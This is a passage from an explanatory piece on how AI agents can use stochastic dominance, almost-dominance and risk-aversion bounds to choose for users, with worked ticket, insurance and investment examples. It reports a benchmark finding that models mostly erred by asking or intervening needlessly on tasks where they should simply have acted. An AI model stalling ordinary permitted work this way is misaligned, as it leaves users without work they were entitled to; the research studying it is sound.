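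Brooks and Hamman, in *Suboptimal Decision Making in Health Plan Choices*, followed about 1,300 employees at one site of a large public employer. When the employer introduced a high-deductible plan in 2015, it paid $170 into the account of each single employee who joined, and the best choice depended on a person's expected bills. A year later it raised the payment to $750, which made the high-deductible plan cheaper for everyone, saving single employees between $150 and $1,400 a year. Two years after that, fewer than 20% had enrolled in it. The employer also introduced an online decision aid that recommended the plan to everyone, but 78% of its users still chose a dominated plan, as did 35% of the people who answered every question about insurance correctly.

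People seem to do better when dominance is easy to see. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) let 308 people choose among three-prize lotteries or put off the choice at a small expected cost. People seldom put it off, and when they did, it was mainly because no lottery dominated or the lotteries were relatively complicated. Health plans have separate numbers for the premium, deductible, spending limit and employer contribution, often on separate pages. The default rule is most useful on menus like these, when a dominating action exists but the user would probably miss it.

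### Funds, routes and learned policies

In investment, dominance rules usually leave many options undominated. Levy notes in *The Empirical Studies* that first-order dominance may leave an investor with almost as many choices as before, and that each further assumption about the investor generally shortens the list. Second-order dominance adds the assumption that the investor is risk-averse, but according to *Subset second-order stochastic dominance for enhanced indexation* (2024), the set of portfolios it leaves undominated is generally very large, and investors need some further way to choose from it.

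A dominating portfolio is particularly unlikely when the user can mix funds. Suppose funds A and B have independent returns, A has the higher average return, and the user can split their savings between them in any proportion. Only the portfolio with everything in A can dominate all the others, because no other has as high an average return. It dominates only if A's worst return is at least as high as B's average return. Otherwise, moving a little money into B improves the average result in the cases where A does worst, and a sufficiently cautious user would prefer the mixture. No ordinary share fund meets this condition against a bond fund. If two independent funds have identical return distributions, an even split dominates every other split, but an agent will rarely find such a pair.

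If two partial routes lead to the same junction and one dominates the other, a route planner can discard the dominated one. In a worked example in *A New Formulation of The Shortest Path Problem with On-Time Arrival Reliability* (2018), neither of two such routes dominates the other, so the algorithm has to extend both. When this happens at many junctions, the number of routes it has to keep can grow quickly.

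Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) counted undominated learned policies in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, where a policy is a complete plan of what to do in each situation. They generated five random two-objective decision problems of each of three sizes and looked for every policy that no other policy dominates. They then removed any policy that a random mixture of the others dominates.

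| Size of problem | Undominated policies (average) | Share left after removing those that a mixture dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, up to 3 steps | 13 | 96% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, up to 5 steps | 372 | 61% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, up to 7 steps | 639 | 53% |

If one policy dominated all the others, every undominated policy would have the same payoff distribution. A dominating policy is therefore unlikely in problems that average hundreds of undominated policies. These problems were tiny compared with booking a trip. The algorithm also merged similar policies to save computing time, so the true averages may be higher.

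However, Röpke and colleagues used a form of first-order dominance with two objectives. With a single objective and a risk-averse user, fewer policies would be undominated. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a similar effect, in which the set of undominated policies is significantly larger when the agent knows only that utility is increasing than when it knows that utility is linear.

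The agent can't safely shorten the list by comparing averages alone. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, a patient wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and values it at the product of the two scores. One treatment is equally likely to score 1 for effectiveness and 0 for comfort, or the reverse, so it averages 0.5 on each. The other always scores 0.45 on both. The first has better averages, but its product is always 0, while the second's is about 0.2. In the largest problems, comparing averages would keep only 3% of the undominated policies, and the policy that suits the user best could be among the 97% discarded.

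### Which tasks are likely to have one

None of these figures comes from tasks given to AI agents. But an agent's tasks often have the same structure as the cases above, so those cases give a rough idea of where the default rule will apply.

| Task | Dominating action? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a specified product from equally reliable sellers | Nearly always | The lowest total price is better whatever happens |
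| Choose between two rates for the same room when free cancellation costs nothing extra | Nearly always | The user gains a right and gives up nothing |
| Save a draft, or hold a fare for free, before committing | Nearly always | Every later option stays open |
| Pay for a precaution, such as a backup | Sometimes | It depends on the cost and the expected loss |
| Choose between two employer health plans | About half the time | Prices partly reflect who enrols |
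| Choose between a fast route and a reliable one | Seldom | The fast route is usually better on average and worse at its worst |
| Buy an extended warranty | Seldom | The price usually exceeds the expected payout |
| Accept an offer or hold out for a better one | Seldom | The offer usually lies between the worst result of waiting and the average |
| Divide savings between funds | Almost never | Higher returns come with more risk |

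When an agent compares prices for the same product, it also has to compare how reliably each seller delivers. Suppose an item is worth $150 to the user and costs $100 from a shop that always delivers. Another seller charges $95, but 1% of the time it keeps the money and doesn't deliver. The shop leaves the user $50 better off for certain, while the other seller leaves them $53.50 better off on average but might lose them $95, so neither offer dominates. If a payment service guaranteed a full refund, the worst case would be missing out on the item, which is still worse than the shop's $50 gain. The cheaper offer would dominate only if its delivery were guaranteed.

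A free, reversible step dominates acting at once if the delay does no harm, because the agent can still do afterwards whatever it would have done. It does not dominate if preparing a draft makes the user miss a deadline, or if a cheaper ticket sells out during a fare hold. Similarly, accepting an employer's matching contribution to a retirement account dominates refusing it if the user can withdraw the money without losing more than the employer put in, but not if the user may need the money before that is possible. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) reports that many employees give up such contributions and choose dominated health plans.

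The agent can apply the rule for sure payoffs to precautions that cost money. A precaution that completely removes a possible loss dominates taking no precaution if it costs no more than the expected loss. Suppose an agent is about to reorganise files that would cost $2,000 to replace, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying them. The expected loss is $2, so a backup that costs $1 dominates. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $0.40 and neither choice dominates, although many people would still pay the dollar.

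Suppose an agent is choosing between a motorway that takes 30 minutes, or 70 if there is a traffic jam, and a back road that always takes 36. If the user prefers shorter trips and is risk-averse about travel time, the back road dominates when the chance of a jam is at least 15%. Below 15%, neither route dominates. The motorway is then faster on average, but it can't dominate while there is any chance of a jam, because a jam would make it much slower than the back road.

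Even the $1 backup stops dominating if it has any chance of failing too, just as insurance did when the insurer rejected some valid claims. Applied literally, the rule therefore gives no answer in many cases where almost everyone would agree on what to do.

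## What to do when no action dominates: leave out extreme users

One fallback is to require agreement among most risk-averse users instead of all of them. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, argue for this with a choice between a sure $1 and a lottery that pays $1 million with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. Neither option dominates, because the lottery has a far higher mean but the dollar has the higher minimum. The lottery fails to dominate if even one concave utility function favors the dollar. One such function equals the payoff up to $1 and stays at 1 above that, so the lottery has an expected utility of only 0.99, while the dollar has a utility of 1. Leshno and Levy expect that everyone in any real sample would take the lottery, and they see no reason to let such a function rule out that choice.

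A developer can follow Leshno and Levy and leave out users whose utility functions bend much more sharply at some outcomes than at others. Another option, which the economist Jack Meyer proposed in 1977, is to leave out users who are too risk-averse or not risk-averse enough.

### Almost second-order dominance

In Leshno and Levy's second example, X pays 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000 and Y pays 5, 20, 25 or 30, all with equal probability. X has the higher mean and the higher minimum. But a user who needs exactly 20 values any larger payoff as 20. For that user, X averages 16 and Y averages 16.25, so the user prefers Y. Raising X's top payoff to 10 billion would not change this preference.

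Leshno and Levy measure how serious such a violation is by comparing areas between the two cumulative distribution functions, F for X and G for Y:

| Payoff range | F − G | Area | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 to 15 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 to 20 | +1/4 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| 20 to 25 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 25 to 30 | −1/4 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 30 to 1,000,000 | −1/4 | −249,992.5 | −249,993.5 |

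X would dominate Y if the running total never rose above zero, but it does at 19. In the original definition, the violation is the area between F and G where F is above G and the running total is positive. Here that is the stretch from 19 to 20, which has an area of 0.25. The violation ratio ε is this area divided by the whole area between F and G, 249,996, or about one in a million. X *almost* second-order dominates Y if its mean is at least as high and ε is no larger than a threshold, which must be below 1/2.

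Leshno and Levy claimed that this condition, at a threshold of ε, picks out the set of all risk-averse users whose utility function has a curvature at any payoff that is at most 1/ε − 1 times its curvature at any other payoff. Curvature here means −u″, the rate at which the slope of the utility function u falls. A threshold of 1/5, for example, allows curvature to vary by up to a factor of four.

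*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) shows by counterexample that the claim is false. Let A pay 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and let B pay 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. A has the higher mean (2.75 against 2.5), and its violation ratio is 1/5. Consider a user whose curvature is 4 between payoffs of 2.5 and 4, and 1 elsewhere. This user is in the permitted set but prefers B by 3/16 of a unit of utility.

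To see what went wrong, let D(t) be A's capped average minus B's, E[min(A, t)] − E[min(B, t)]. If all payoffs lie between a and b, then

E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = u′(b) × (difference in means) + ∫ −u″(t) D(t) dt,

with the integral running from a to b. This is the continuous form of the weighted sum used earlier to show that capped utilities are enough. D is negative from 2.5 all the way to 4, and each of those payoffs counts against A in proportion to the user's curvature there. The original definition stopped counting at 3, where F drops below G, although A had not yet made up the lost ground.

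The corrected violation ratio of Tzeng and colleagues uses D itself:

ε = (area where D is negative) ÷ (total area between D and zero).

N is the total area where D is negative, and P is the total area where it is positive. The permitted user who likes A least has the highest curvature, M, wherever D is negative and the lowest, m, wherever it is positive. The integral is then mP − MN, which is nonnegative as long as M/m is at most P/N, or equivalently 1/ε − 1. In the counterexample, N is 3/16 and P is 5/16, so ε is 3/8 and the guarantee covers only users whose curvature varies by a factor of 5/3 or less.

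The corrected measure puts X's violation in the second example at about one in 80 billion. The rule also selects the $1 backup in the case that ended the previous section. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the files, a backup that fails 1% of the time doesn't dominate having no backup, but its violation ratio is only about one in 400 million.

Almost dominance is much less useful when the choice involves a real trade-off. Over payoffs from $300 to $700, the violation ratio of the $300 non-refundable ticket against the $420 refundable one is 0.98, which is too high for almost dominance. The refundable ticket doesn't almost dominate either, because its mean payoff is lower. The agent still needs to ask the traveller, hold back or use another fallback.

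### The range of payoffs and other complications

That figure of 0.98 depends on where the range ends. Above the top payoff, D stays at the difference in means, so every extra dollar of range adds to the positive area. With no upper limit the area is infinite, so the second-order ratio generally needs a bounded range when the means differ, as *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) notes. If an agent used a range of $300 to $13,100, the cheap ticket's ratio would fall to 5%, even though the tickets were the same. The permitted users would now need some curvature all the way up to $13,100, which forces their utility to be nearly straight between $300 and $700. A developer who publishes a threshold therefore has to publish the range too to specify which users the rule covers.

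The agent should also use the same range for the whole menu. The corrected condition then amounts to agreement among a fixed set of users, so it can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ratio alone doesn't rule out such cycles. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) makes this distinction between measuring a deviation from dominance and defining an order.

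Full first-order dominance implies full second-order dominance, but almost first-order dominance does not imply almost second-order dominance at the same threshold. Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013) proved this for the corrected definition in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*. At a threshold of 0.45, for example, the cheap ticket passes the almost first-order test, because its first-order ratio is 70/160, or about 0.44, but it fails the almost second-order test.

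The second-order definition limits how much a user's curvature varies, but not how risk-averse the user is. A utility function with constant curvature qualifies at every threshold, even if its slope falls to zero at $700 and the last dollar is worth nothing. Such a user prefers the refundable ticket. *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) raises a similar concern about a related family of orders, which imply infinite risk aversion at the upper end of the range. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* (Luo and Tan, 2020) addresses the problem with a version of the definition that can also exclude extremely risk-averse users. This version has a simple closed form that relates the violation to the difference in means, and an agent that doesn't know the full distributions can sometimes show that it holds from the means and variances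 alone.

### Bounds on risk aversion

Meyer's approach works directly with the coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

which is the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. The developer chooses a lower and an upper bound, and the agent takes an action if every user whose r(x) stays between them at every payoff finds it at least as good as each alternative. For dollar payoffs r has units of "per dollar", but it translates into something more familiar. A user with r = 0.001 would pay about $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100, and a user with r = 0.002 would pay about $10.

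The cheap ticket and the $420 refundable ticket show what the bounds do:

| Bounds on r (per dollar) | Would pay to avoid ±$100 | Ticket that all these users accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to infinity | Anything from $0 to $100 | None |
| 0 to 0.002 | $0 to $10 | None |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | $5 to $10 | None |
| 0 to 0.001 | $0 to $5 | $300, non-refundable |
| 0.002 to infinity | $10 or more | $420, refundable |
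| Exactly 0.0015 | About $7.50 | $420, refundable |

With bounds of zero and infinity, the rule is ordinary second-order dominance. As the bounds tighten, the rule covers fewer users, so the agent can rank more pairs of actions. When the bounds meet at a single number, only the CARA utility function with that α remains, and every menu has a best action. (If the bounds vary with x and meet everywhere, the remaining function need not be CARA.) The preferred ticket changes at r = 1/809 (about 0.0012), the reciprocal of the riskiness computed earlier for this gamble. Caballé and Esteban (2007) show in *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion* that such a threshold level of risk aversion exists for any pair of distributions.

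Laudagé and Liebrich (2025), in *Meyer risk measures*, describe a lower bound on risk aversion by a utility function v, so the agent considers only users at least as risk-averse as v. If this is the only bound, the agent replaces every payoff x with v(x) and runs the ordinary second-order test on the results.

With two bounds there is generally no closed-form test, but the agent can look for the permitted user who likes A least. It starts at the highest payoff and works down, keeping a running total of A's expected-utility advantage from the payoffs above. It applies the upper bound on r while the total is positive, because a more risk-averse user gives less weight to gains higher up, and the lower bound while the total is negative. If the total is not negative at the bottom, every permitted user accepts A. For pairs like the tickets, whose cumulative distribution functions cross only once,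 the agent only needs to check one CARA user at one of the bounds. *Almost stochastic dominance* (Liu and Meyer, 2025) gives closed-form conditions for such pairs and proposes bounds of this kind as an alternative definition of almost dominance.

A very loose upper bound on r is enough to settle Leshno and Levy's first case. Only users whose r exceeds about 4.6 per dollar at some payoffs could prefer the sure $1. A CARA user with an r of 4.6 would pay 85 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing a dollar.

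A lower bound on risk aversion is useful when users who are close to risk-neutral prevent one option from dominating. Laudagé and Liebrich compare a 25% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, with a lottery that pays $400,000 with probability 75% and loses $100,000 with probability 25%. They consider it reasonable to prefer the first, which can't lose money, but it does not dominate because the second has the higher mean ($275,000 against $250,000). Everyone with r of at least 0.000011 prefers the first, that is, anyone who would pay at least about $550 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. For an agent with real customers, excluding everyone below that bound is harder to defend than the previous exclusion, because many sensible people are close to risk-neutral.

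Limits on absolute risk aversion, r, also need to suit the size of the stakes. A CARA user with r = 0.001 would pay about $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100, which seems moderate. The same user would pay about $9,300 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000, so an upper limit of 0.001 excludes hardly anyone at those stakes. Liu and Meyer also allow bounds on *relative* risk aversion, x × r(x), which make the limit on r fall as wealth rises. These bounds are better for an agent that handles both taxi fares and pensions, provided it knows the user's wealth roughly.

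### How large a violation people accept

Leshno and Levy call the choice of ε subjective and suggest an experiment to inform it. The researcher offers people a choice between X and Y from the second example, starts with a modest top payoff for X, such as 50, and raises it until 95% of them choose X. The violation ratio at that point is the threshold.

Huang, Kan and colleagues (2021) used a much larger sample in *Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles*, with 939,690 observations of drivers choosing a deductible for car-theft insurance. A driver who pays extra for a low deductible turns down a cheaper policy that would leave a larger bill after a theft. If that choice reflects the driver's preferences, it sets an upper limit on the violation ratio the driver would accept.

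| Share of low-deductible policyholders covered | Upper limit on ε | Top payoff at which X almost dominates Y |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0014 | About 118 |
| 99% | 0.0405 | About 40 |
| 95% | 0.0732 | About 35 |

The last column applies these limits to the corrected ratio in Leshno and Levy's example, ending the range at X's top payoff. The translation is rough, because Huang and colleagues worked with a generalised form of almost dominance, but it gives a sense of how permissive the limits are. With a threshold of 0.04, the agent could choose an option paying 9, 15, 30 or 41 over one paying 5, 20, 25 or 30.

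Leaving out the most cautious 1% of policyholders raises the limit almost thirtyfold, so the estimate for "all" depends on a small number of people. Some of them may have made a mistake, as many employees did with their health plans. If so, the limits in the table are too strict. But they are upper limits, so the violations that people would really accept could be smaller. A developer should treat 0.04 as only an informed guess for insurance-sized stakes.

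Even a strict threshold makes testing easier. In the worked menu, any chance that A would fail and pay nothing destroyed its dominance over B. With a 0.3% failure rate, about the highest consistent with 1,000 clean runs, A's violation ratio is only 0.004. That passes a threshold of 0.04, but a threshold of 0.0014 would require about 3,000 clean runs. Baíllo and colleagues build such tests, with the null hypothesis that the ratio is at or above the threshold.

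*An Interval Approach to Measuring Decision Maker Preferences* (King and Robison, 1981) gives a way to set Meyer's bounds by measuring an interval for a person's risk aversion. The analyst decides how narrow to make the interval. In the paper's test, these intervals were less likely than single utility functions to rule out an option the person actually preferred. The test used real choices to measure the trade-off behind the tickets table, in which a narrower interval settles more decisions but is more likely to be wrong about the person.

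Another method starts with a rough utility function for the user and keeps only functions close to it. *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (Hu and Stepanyan, 2018) sets the distance using the lottery tickets that an investor called Hannah would buy. Each ticket costs $1 and pays $2 or nothing. Hannah readily buys tickets with a 99%, 90% or 85% chance of winning but hesitates at 80%. If the starting point is a square-root utility function, buying the 85% ticket remains the right choice for every permitted function within a distance of 0.045, so 0.045 becomes the required margin for other decisions. A larger margin protects more users, whereas a larger violation ratio protects fewer. The method takes only five quick questions, but it needs a starting utility function, which a new user's agent doesn't have.

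### Who loses protection

"Most users" is a loose description of what the threshold does. A threshold of 0.05 leaves out a set of utility functions, not 5% of users, and how many people have those functions is an empirical question.

Some of those functions are ordinary. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1/x², so its curvature varies by a factor of 25 between a lowest payoff and one five times as high. A threshold of 0.04 allows only a factor of 24. If the lowest payoff is zero, no threshold admits the logarithm, as Leshno and Levy acknowledge, or the power functions that economists use routinely. *Comment on "Aging population, retirement, and risk taking"* (2020) criticises research that used almost dominance to argue that people investing for longer should hold more shares. The argument needs a lower limit on marginal utility that many commonly accepted preferences do not meet, and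 for some standard preferences the best mix moves towards bonds as the horizon lengthens.

Leaving out extreme users also leaves out some users with a bill to pay. Leshno and Levy's extreme investor, who has no use for anything above $1, is hard to imagine, but it is easy to imagine a tenant with the same shape of utility function, who needs $900 by Friday and has little use for a further $50 this week. Leshno and Levy write that nobody will ever know whether their investor exists, and that if one does, "most" decision makers doesn't include that person. This is a fair answer for a theory of typical investors but a poor one for an agent with a million customers, some of whom will be short of money on any given day.

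An excluded user may still like the chosen action. But when the choice is wrong for them, it tends to be too risky, because almost dominance and upper bounds on r both disregard some users' aversion to bad outcomes in favor of a better average. *Portfolio Optimization Based on Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* found in market data that portfolios chosen by the relaxed rule generally had higher average returns than those chosen by full second-order dominance, but also more variation and risk. The users most exposed to that risk are those with the least to fall back on, whom a cautious default was meant to protect.

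Relaxing the rule is easiest to justify when the violation is tiny and the possible loss is small in absolute terms. The backup that might fail and the lottery against the sure dollar both meet these conditions. At worst, the backup leaves the user $1 worse off than having no backup. If the user could lose their rent money, a small ε is a weak reason to relax the rule, because ε is a ratio and can be small merely because the possible gains are huge.

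### Choosing and disclosing the threshold

The developer has to fix the threshold ε before the agent sees the menu. Leshno and Levy allow any ε below 1/2. Guo and colleagues point out in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost* (2013) that with a limit this loose, almost dominance can appear between prospects that barely differ. They recommend setting a much smaller limit in advance, such as 5%. They also describe a stricter check, which is to find the largest violation each member of a group would accept and act only if the actual violation is below all of these. A developer could run this check with a panel of its own customers, using the kind of choices the agent will make.

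For most products, it is better to state the policy as bounds on risk aversion, because customers can compare themselves with a concrete gamble, while few could say whether the curvature of their utility function varies by a factor of 24. A travel agent's notice might read: "If no option suits every cautious customer, we choose one that suits anyone who would pay at most $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. If you are more cautious than that, tell us and we will ask before booking." For the two tickets, this accurately describes the rule with bounds of 0 and 0.001, and it warns the traveller with the hotel bill that the agent would buy the $300 fare.

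A developer that prefers almost dominance should publish the version of the definition, the payoff range and the threshold it uses, along with its evidence for the threshold. *Generalized almost stochastic dominance* attributes the method's failure to catch on in practice partly to mismatches between the conditions people tested and the users those conditions were supposed to represent, and a vague disclosure would repeat that mistake.

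A separate cap on losses is worth adding whichever method the developer uses. For example, the agent could be barred from applying the relaxed rule when the chosen action could leave the user more than $50 worse off than the best worst case among the available actions. This cap would allow the backup and block the $300 ticket, whose worst case is $280 below the refundable one. The agent should also record when it relied on the relaxed rule and what the violation was, so that the developer can check whether the customers who complain are the ones the rule was meant to leave out.

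## What to do when no action dominates: ask, hold back or choose cautiously

Relaxing the dominance rule doesn't always identify a single best action, and it is too risky when the user could lose money they need. In either case, the agent can ask the user, stay with the reference option, or use another rule to choose among the undominated actions, and these fallbacks can lead to very different choices.

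Suppose again that the traveller has $1,000 and that the meeting has a 1/4 chance of moving. If the agent books nothing, the traveller buys a ticket once the date is settled, which costs $600 if the meeting stays and $400 if it moves.

| Option | Left if the meeting stays | Left if it moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, no refund | $700 | $300 | $600 |
| $360, $200 change fee | $640 | $440 | $590 |
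| $420, refundable | $580 | $580 | $580 |
| $450, refundable | $550 | $550 | $550 |
| Wait (the reference option) | $400 | $600 | $450 |

The $420 ticket dominates both the $450 ticket and waiting, so the agent can drop those two. It can't rank the remaining three by dominance, because a cheaper ticket has a higher average but a lower worst case.

### Ask the question that separates the options

Before asking, the agent should check whether the user's answer could change its choice. The logarithmic and square-root travellers of the first section disagreed about the $300 and $420 tickets, but both like the $360 ticket best. Its certainty equivalent is $583 for the logarithmic traveller and $586 for the square-root traveller. If the agent knew that its user was one of these two, it could buy the $360 ticket without finding out which.

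Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a general rule. The agent acts if some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If the request is feasible but no action is acceptable under all those preferences, the agent asks the user about their preferences. If nothing satisfies the user's constraints, the agent proposes the smallest permitted change to them, because learning more about preferences would not help. The second-order dominance default is the first part of this rule, where the possible preferences are all increasing concave utility functions.

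To test whether models can follow the rule, Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Each task is paired with another that has the same source of uncertainty, and the model should act in one and ask a question or make a repair in the other. For example, a group choosing an apartment might leave one comparison between apartments unstated. In one task the same apartment is best however that comparison turns out, while in the other the best apartment depends on it.

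GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. On about 14% of those tasks it stepped in needlessly instead of acting, and on fewer than 1% of the others it failed to step in. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

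Models did better when they had to give evidence for their answers. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues specified the form of the answer, which raised Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 94.58%. When they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, accuracy rose to 97.59%. An agent choosing under uncertainty could likewise list the undominated actions, and the kind of user who would want each, before it decides to send a message.

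The benchmark varies preference orderings, group objectives and constraints, but not attitudes to risk, and the models did not have to compare lotteries. It provides evidence that models ask too often, but little evidence about whether they can recognise a dominating action. An agent can run the dominance test in code instead of relying on the model's judgement to recognise one.

A good question separates the remaining actions. A question about a small gamble does this better than a 0-to-10 rating of willingness to take risks, which is too coarse. If the traveller has constant absolute risk aversion, someone who would pay less than about $4 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100 should get the $300 ticket, someone who would pay between $4 and $12 should get the $360 ticket, and someone who would pay more should get the $420 ticket. With only three candidates, it is simplest to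 show the traveller how much money each ticket would leave them with if the meeting stays and if it moves. This also works for travellers whose preferences don't fit a simple formula.

The agent can work out how much the answer could be worth. If it would otherwise buy the $420 ticket, the traveller is sure to have $580 left. A risk-averse traveller never values a ticket above its average payoff, and the highest average is $600, so the wrong choice costs them at most the equivalent of $20 in sure money. If the agent would otherwise buy the $300 ticket, the wrong choice could cost up to $290. The loss is that large when the traveller badly needs slightly more than $300 but hardly minds risk above that level, and so values the $360 ticket at almost its full average of $590. Either amount justifies a short message, but a difference of 50 cents would not, especially if the agent makes dozens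 of such choices a week.

### Hold back, or improve on the reference option

Holding back is a mistake on this menu, even though it commits the user to nothing, because every risk-averse traveller would rather have the $420 ticket than wait. The agent should test the reference option like any other action before it decides to do nothing.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, use a reference option as a minimum standard. The agent considers only actions that dominate it and chooses the one that does best on some objective, such as average payoff. For example, a portfolio manager can look for the highest average return among portfolios that second-order dominate a market index. Dai and colleagues point out that no risk-averse investor would prefer the index to the chosen portfolio.

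On the ticket menu, the $300 ticket fails because its worst case, $300, is below the $400 that the traveller can count on by waiting. The $360, $420 and $450 tickets all pass, and the agent buys the $360 one because it has the highest average. Every risk-averse traveller is at least as well off with this ticket as if the agent had done nothing, although some would have preferred another ticket.

The rule also amounts to choosing a utility function. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed that the Lagrange multipliers for the dominance constraints, which measure how strongly the constraints push against the objective, are themselves concave utility functions. In this example, the agent makes the same choice as someone who maximises

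E[X] + λ E[min(X, 400)]

for any λ above 0.4. Such a person values each dollar below $400 at least 40% more than each dollar above it. The figure of $400 comes from the price of a last-minute ticket, though, and not from anything the agent knows about the traveller.

The rule is much stricter when the reference option is a sure amount, because another option can dominate it only by never leaving less. Suppose the traveller already holds the $450 refundable ticket, so doing nothing leaves a sure $550. Only the $420 ticket then passes. Likewise, an agent that compares investments with cash can't buy any fund that might lose money, however good its average return.

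More generally, the agent holds back unless another action on the menu dominates the reference option of doing nothing. The rule also allows more risk when the reference option is worse. If the last-minute fare were $700 instead of $600, waiting could leave the traveller with only $300. The $300 ticket would then pass the rule's test, and the agent would buy it. The rule would therefore expose a traveller with poor alternatives to more risk, although that traveller may be the least able to bear it.

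Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply a first-order version of this idea to training language models. Their method scores how harmful a model's responses are and compares the distribution of scores with that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Earlier methods limited only the average harm, which can be low even when a few responses are severely harmful. The new method produced less harmful responses than one such method and remained competitive on helpfulness.

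Because exact dominance is hard to optimise, Chittepu and colleagues train on a substitute. They line up the two distributions from the least to the most harmful response, add up the gaps wherever the new model is less harmful, and require the total to be large enough. This encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it, because the sum leaves out the places where the new model is more harmful. A model could in principle meet the requirement while its worst responses get worse.

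### Prepare for the least favourable utility function

The agent can also use what it knows about the user to narrow down the possible utility functions, and then choose the action that does best in the worst case among them. This information can be general, such as that the user is risk-averse, or specific, such as that the user prefers one particular lottery to another. Armbruster and Delage (2015) developed this approach in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) calls it preference robust optimisation.

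Certainty equivalents are the best way to measure the worst case, and one of the versions that Armbruster and Delage propose uses them. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the person's choices unchanged but multiplies their expected utilities by ten, so a comparison of raw utilities depends on an arbitrary scale. Certainty equivalents are in dollars and don't have this problem.

The table gives each ticket's lowest certainty equivalent among the travellers who fit what the agent knows. In the second and third rows, the agent has seen the traveller make one earlier choice, with the same odds of a move.

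| What the agent knows | $300 ticket | $360 ticket | $420 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller is risk-averse | $300 | $440 | $580 |
| Also chose the $300 ticket over a $430 refundable one | $570 | $574 | $580 |
| Also chose the $300 ticket over a $410 refundable one | $590 | $585 | $580 |

If the agent knows only that the traveller is risk-averse, it has to allow for extreme caution, and an extremely cautious traveller might value a ticket at little more than its worst payoff. The rule then reduces to choosing the ticket with the highest minimum payoff, so the agent buys the $420 ticket. In the second row, the traveller gave up a sure $570 for the $300 ticket and so must value that ticket at $570 or more. This also limits how little the traveller can value the $360 ticket. The utility function consistent with that choice that values the $360 ticket least is straight except for one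 bend at about $574. The agent still buys the $420 ticket. In the third row, the traveller gave up a sure $590, and the agent buys the $300 ticket.

A single past choice can thus move the agent from the safest ticket to the riskiest. This is efficient if the choice reflects what the traveller wants, but the choice may have been a mistake, as some in Bruner's experiment probably were. The agent should wait for a second or third consistent choice before treating the evidence as firm.

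An agent using the worst-case rule can also ignore the preferences of most of the users it might be serving. Suppose it knows only that a traveller has constant absolute risk aversion and would pay between $5 and $15 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. The $360 ticket is better over most of that range. But a more risk-averse person has a lower certainty equivalent for every gamble, so the worst case always comes from the top of the range, where the $420 ticket is better. Whenever one possible attitude is more risk-averse than all the others, the agent acts as if the user had that attitude.

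### Assume the most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak's Risk Principle supports a similar choice for ethical reasons. When we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of an acquaintance with a hurt shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice, because we shouldn't impose a risk that the person might not accept.

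Buchak contrasts this with matters of taste. Knowing that most people prefer chocolate ice cream is a reason to buy chocolate for someone else. But we aren't entitled to take a risk for a stranger just because most people would take it, when a sizeable minority would refuse.

To apply the principle, the agent needs a formula for cautious attitudes. Buchak uses a rank-dependent theory like the one described earlier, with a risk function r as the weighting function. One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p². If utility is equal to dollars, the value of a ticket is

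lowest payoff + r(3/4) × (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

With r(p) = p², the three tickets are worth $525, $552.50 and $580, so the agent buys the $420 one. It would make the same choice for any r(3/4) below 0.7, only slightly less than the actual probability of 0.75. But if the chance of the meeting moving were below about 16%, the person with r(p) = p² would prefer the riskier $300 ticket. Buchak likewise thinks we should use heat if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

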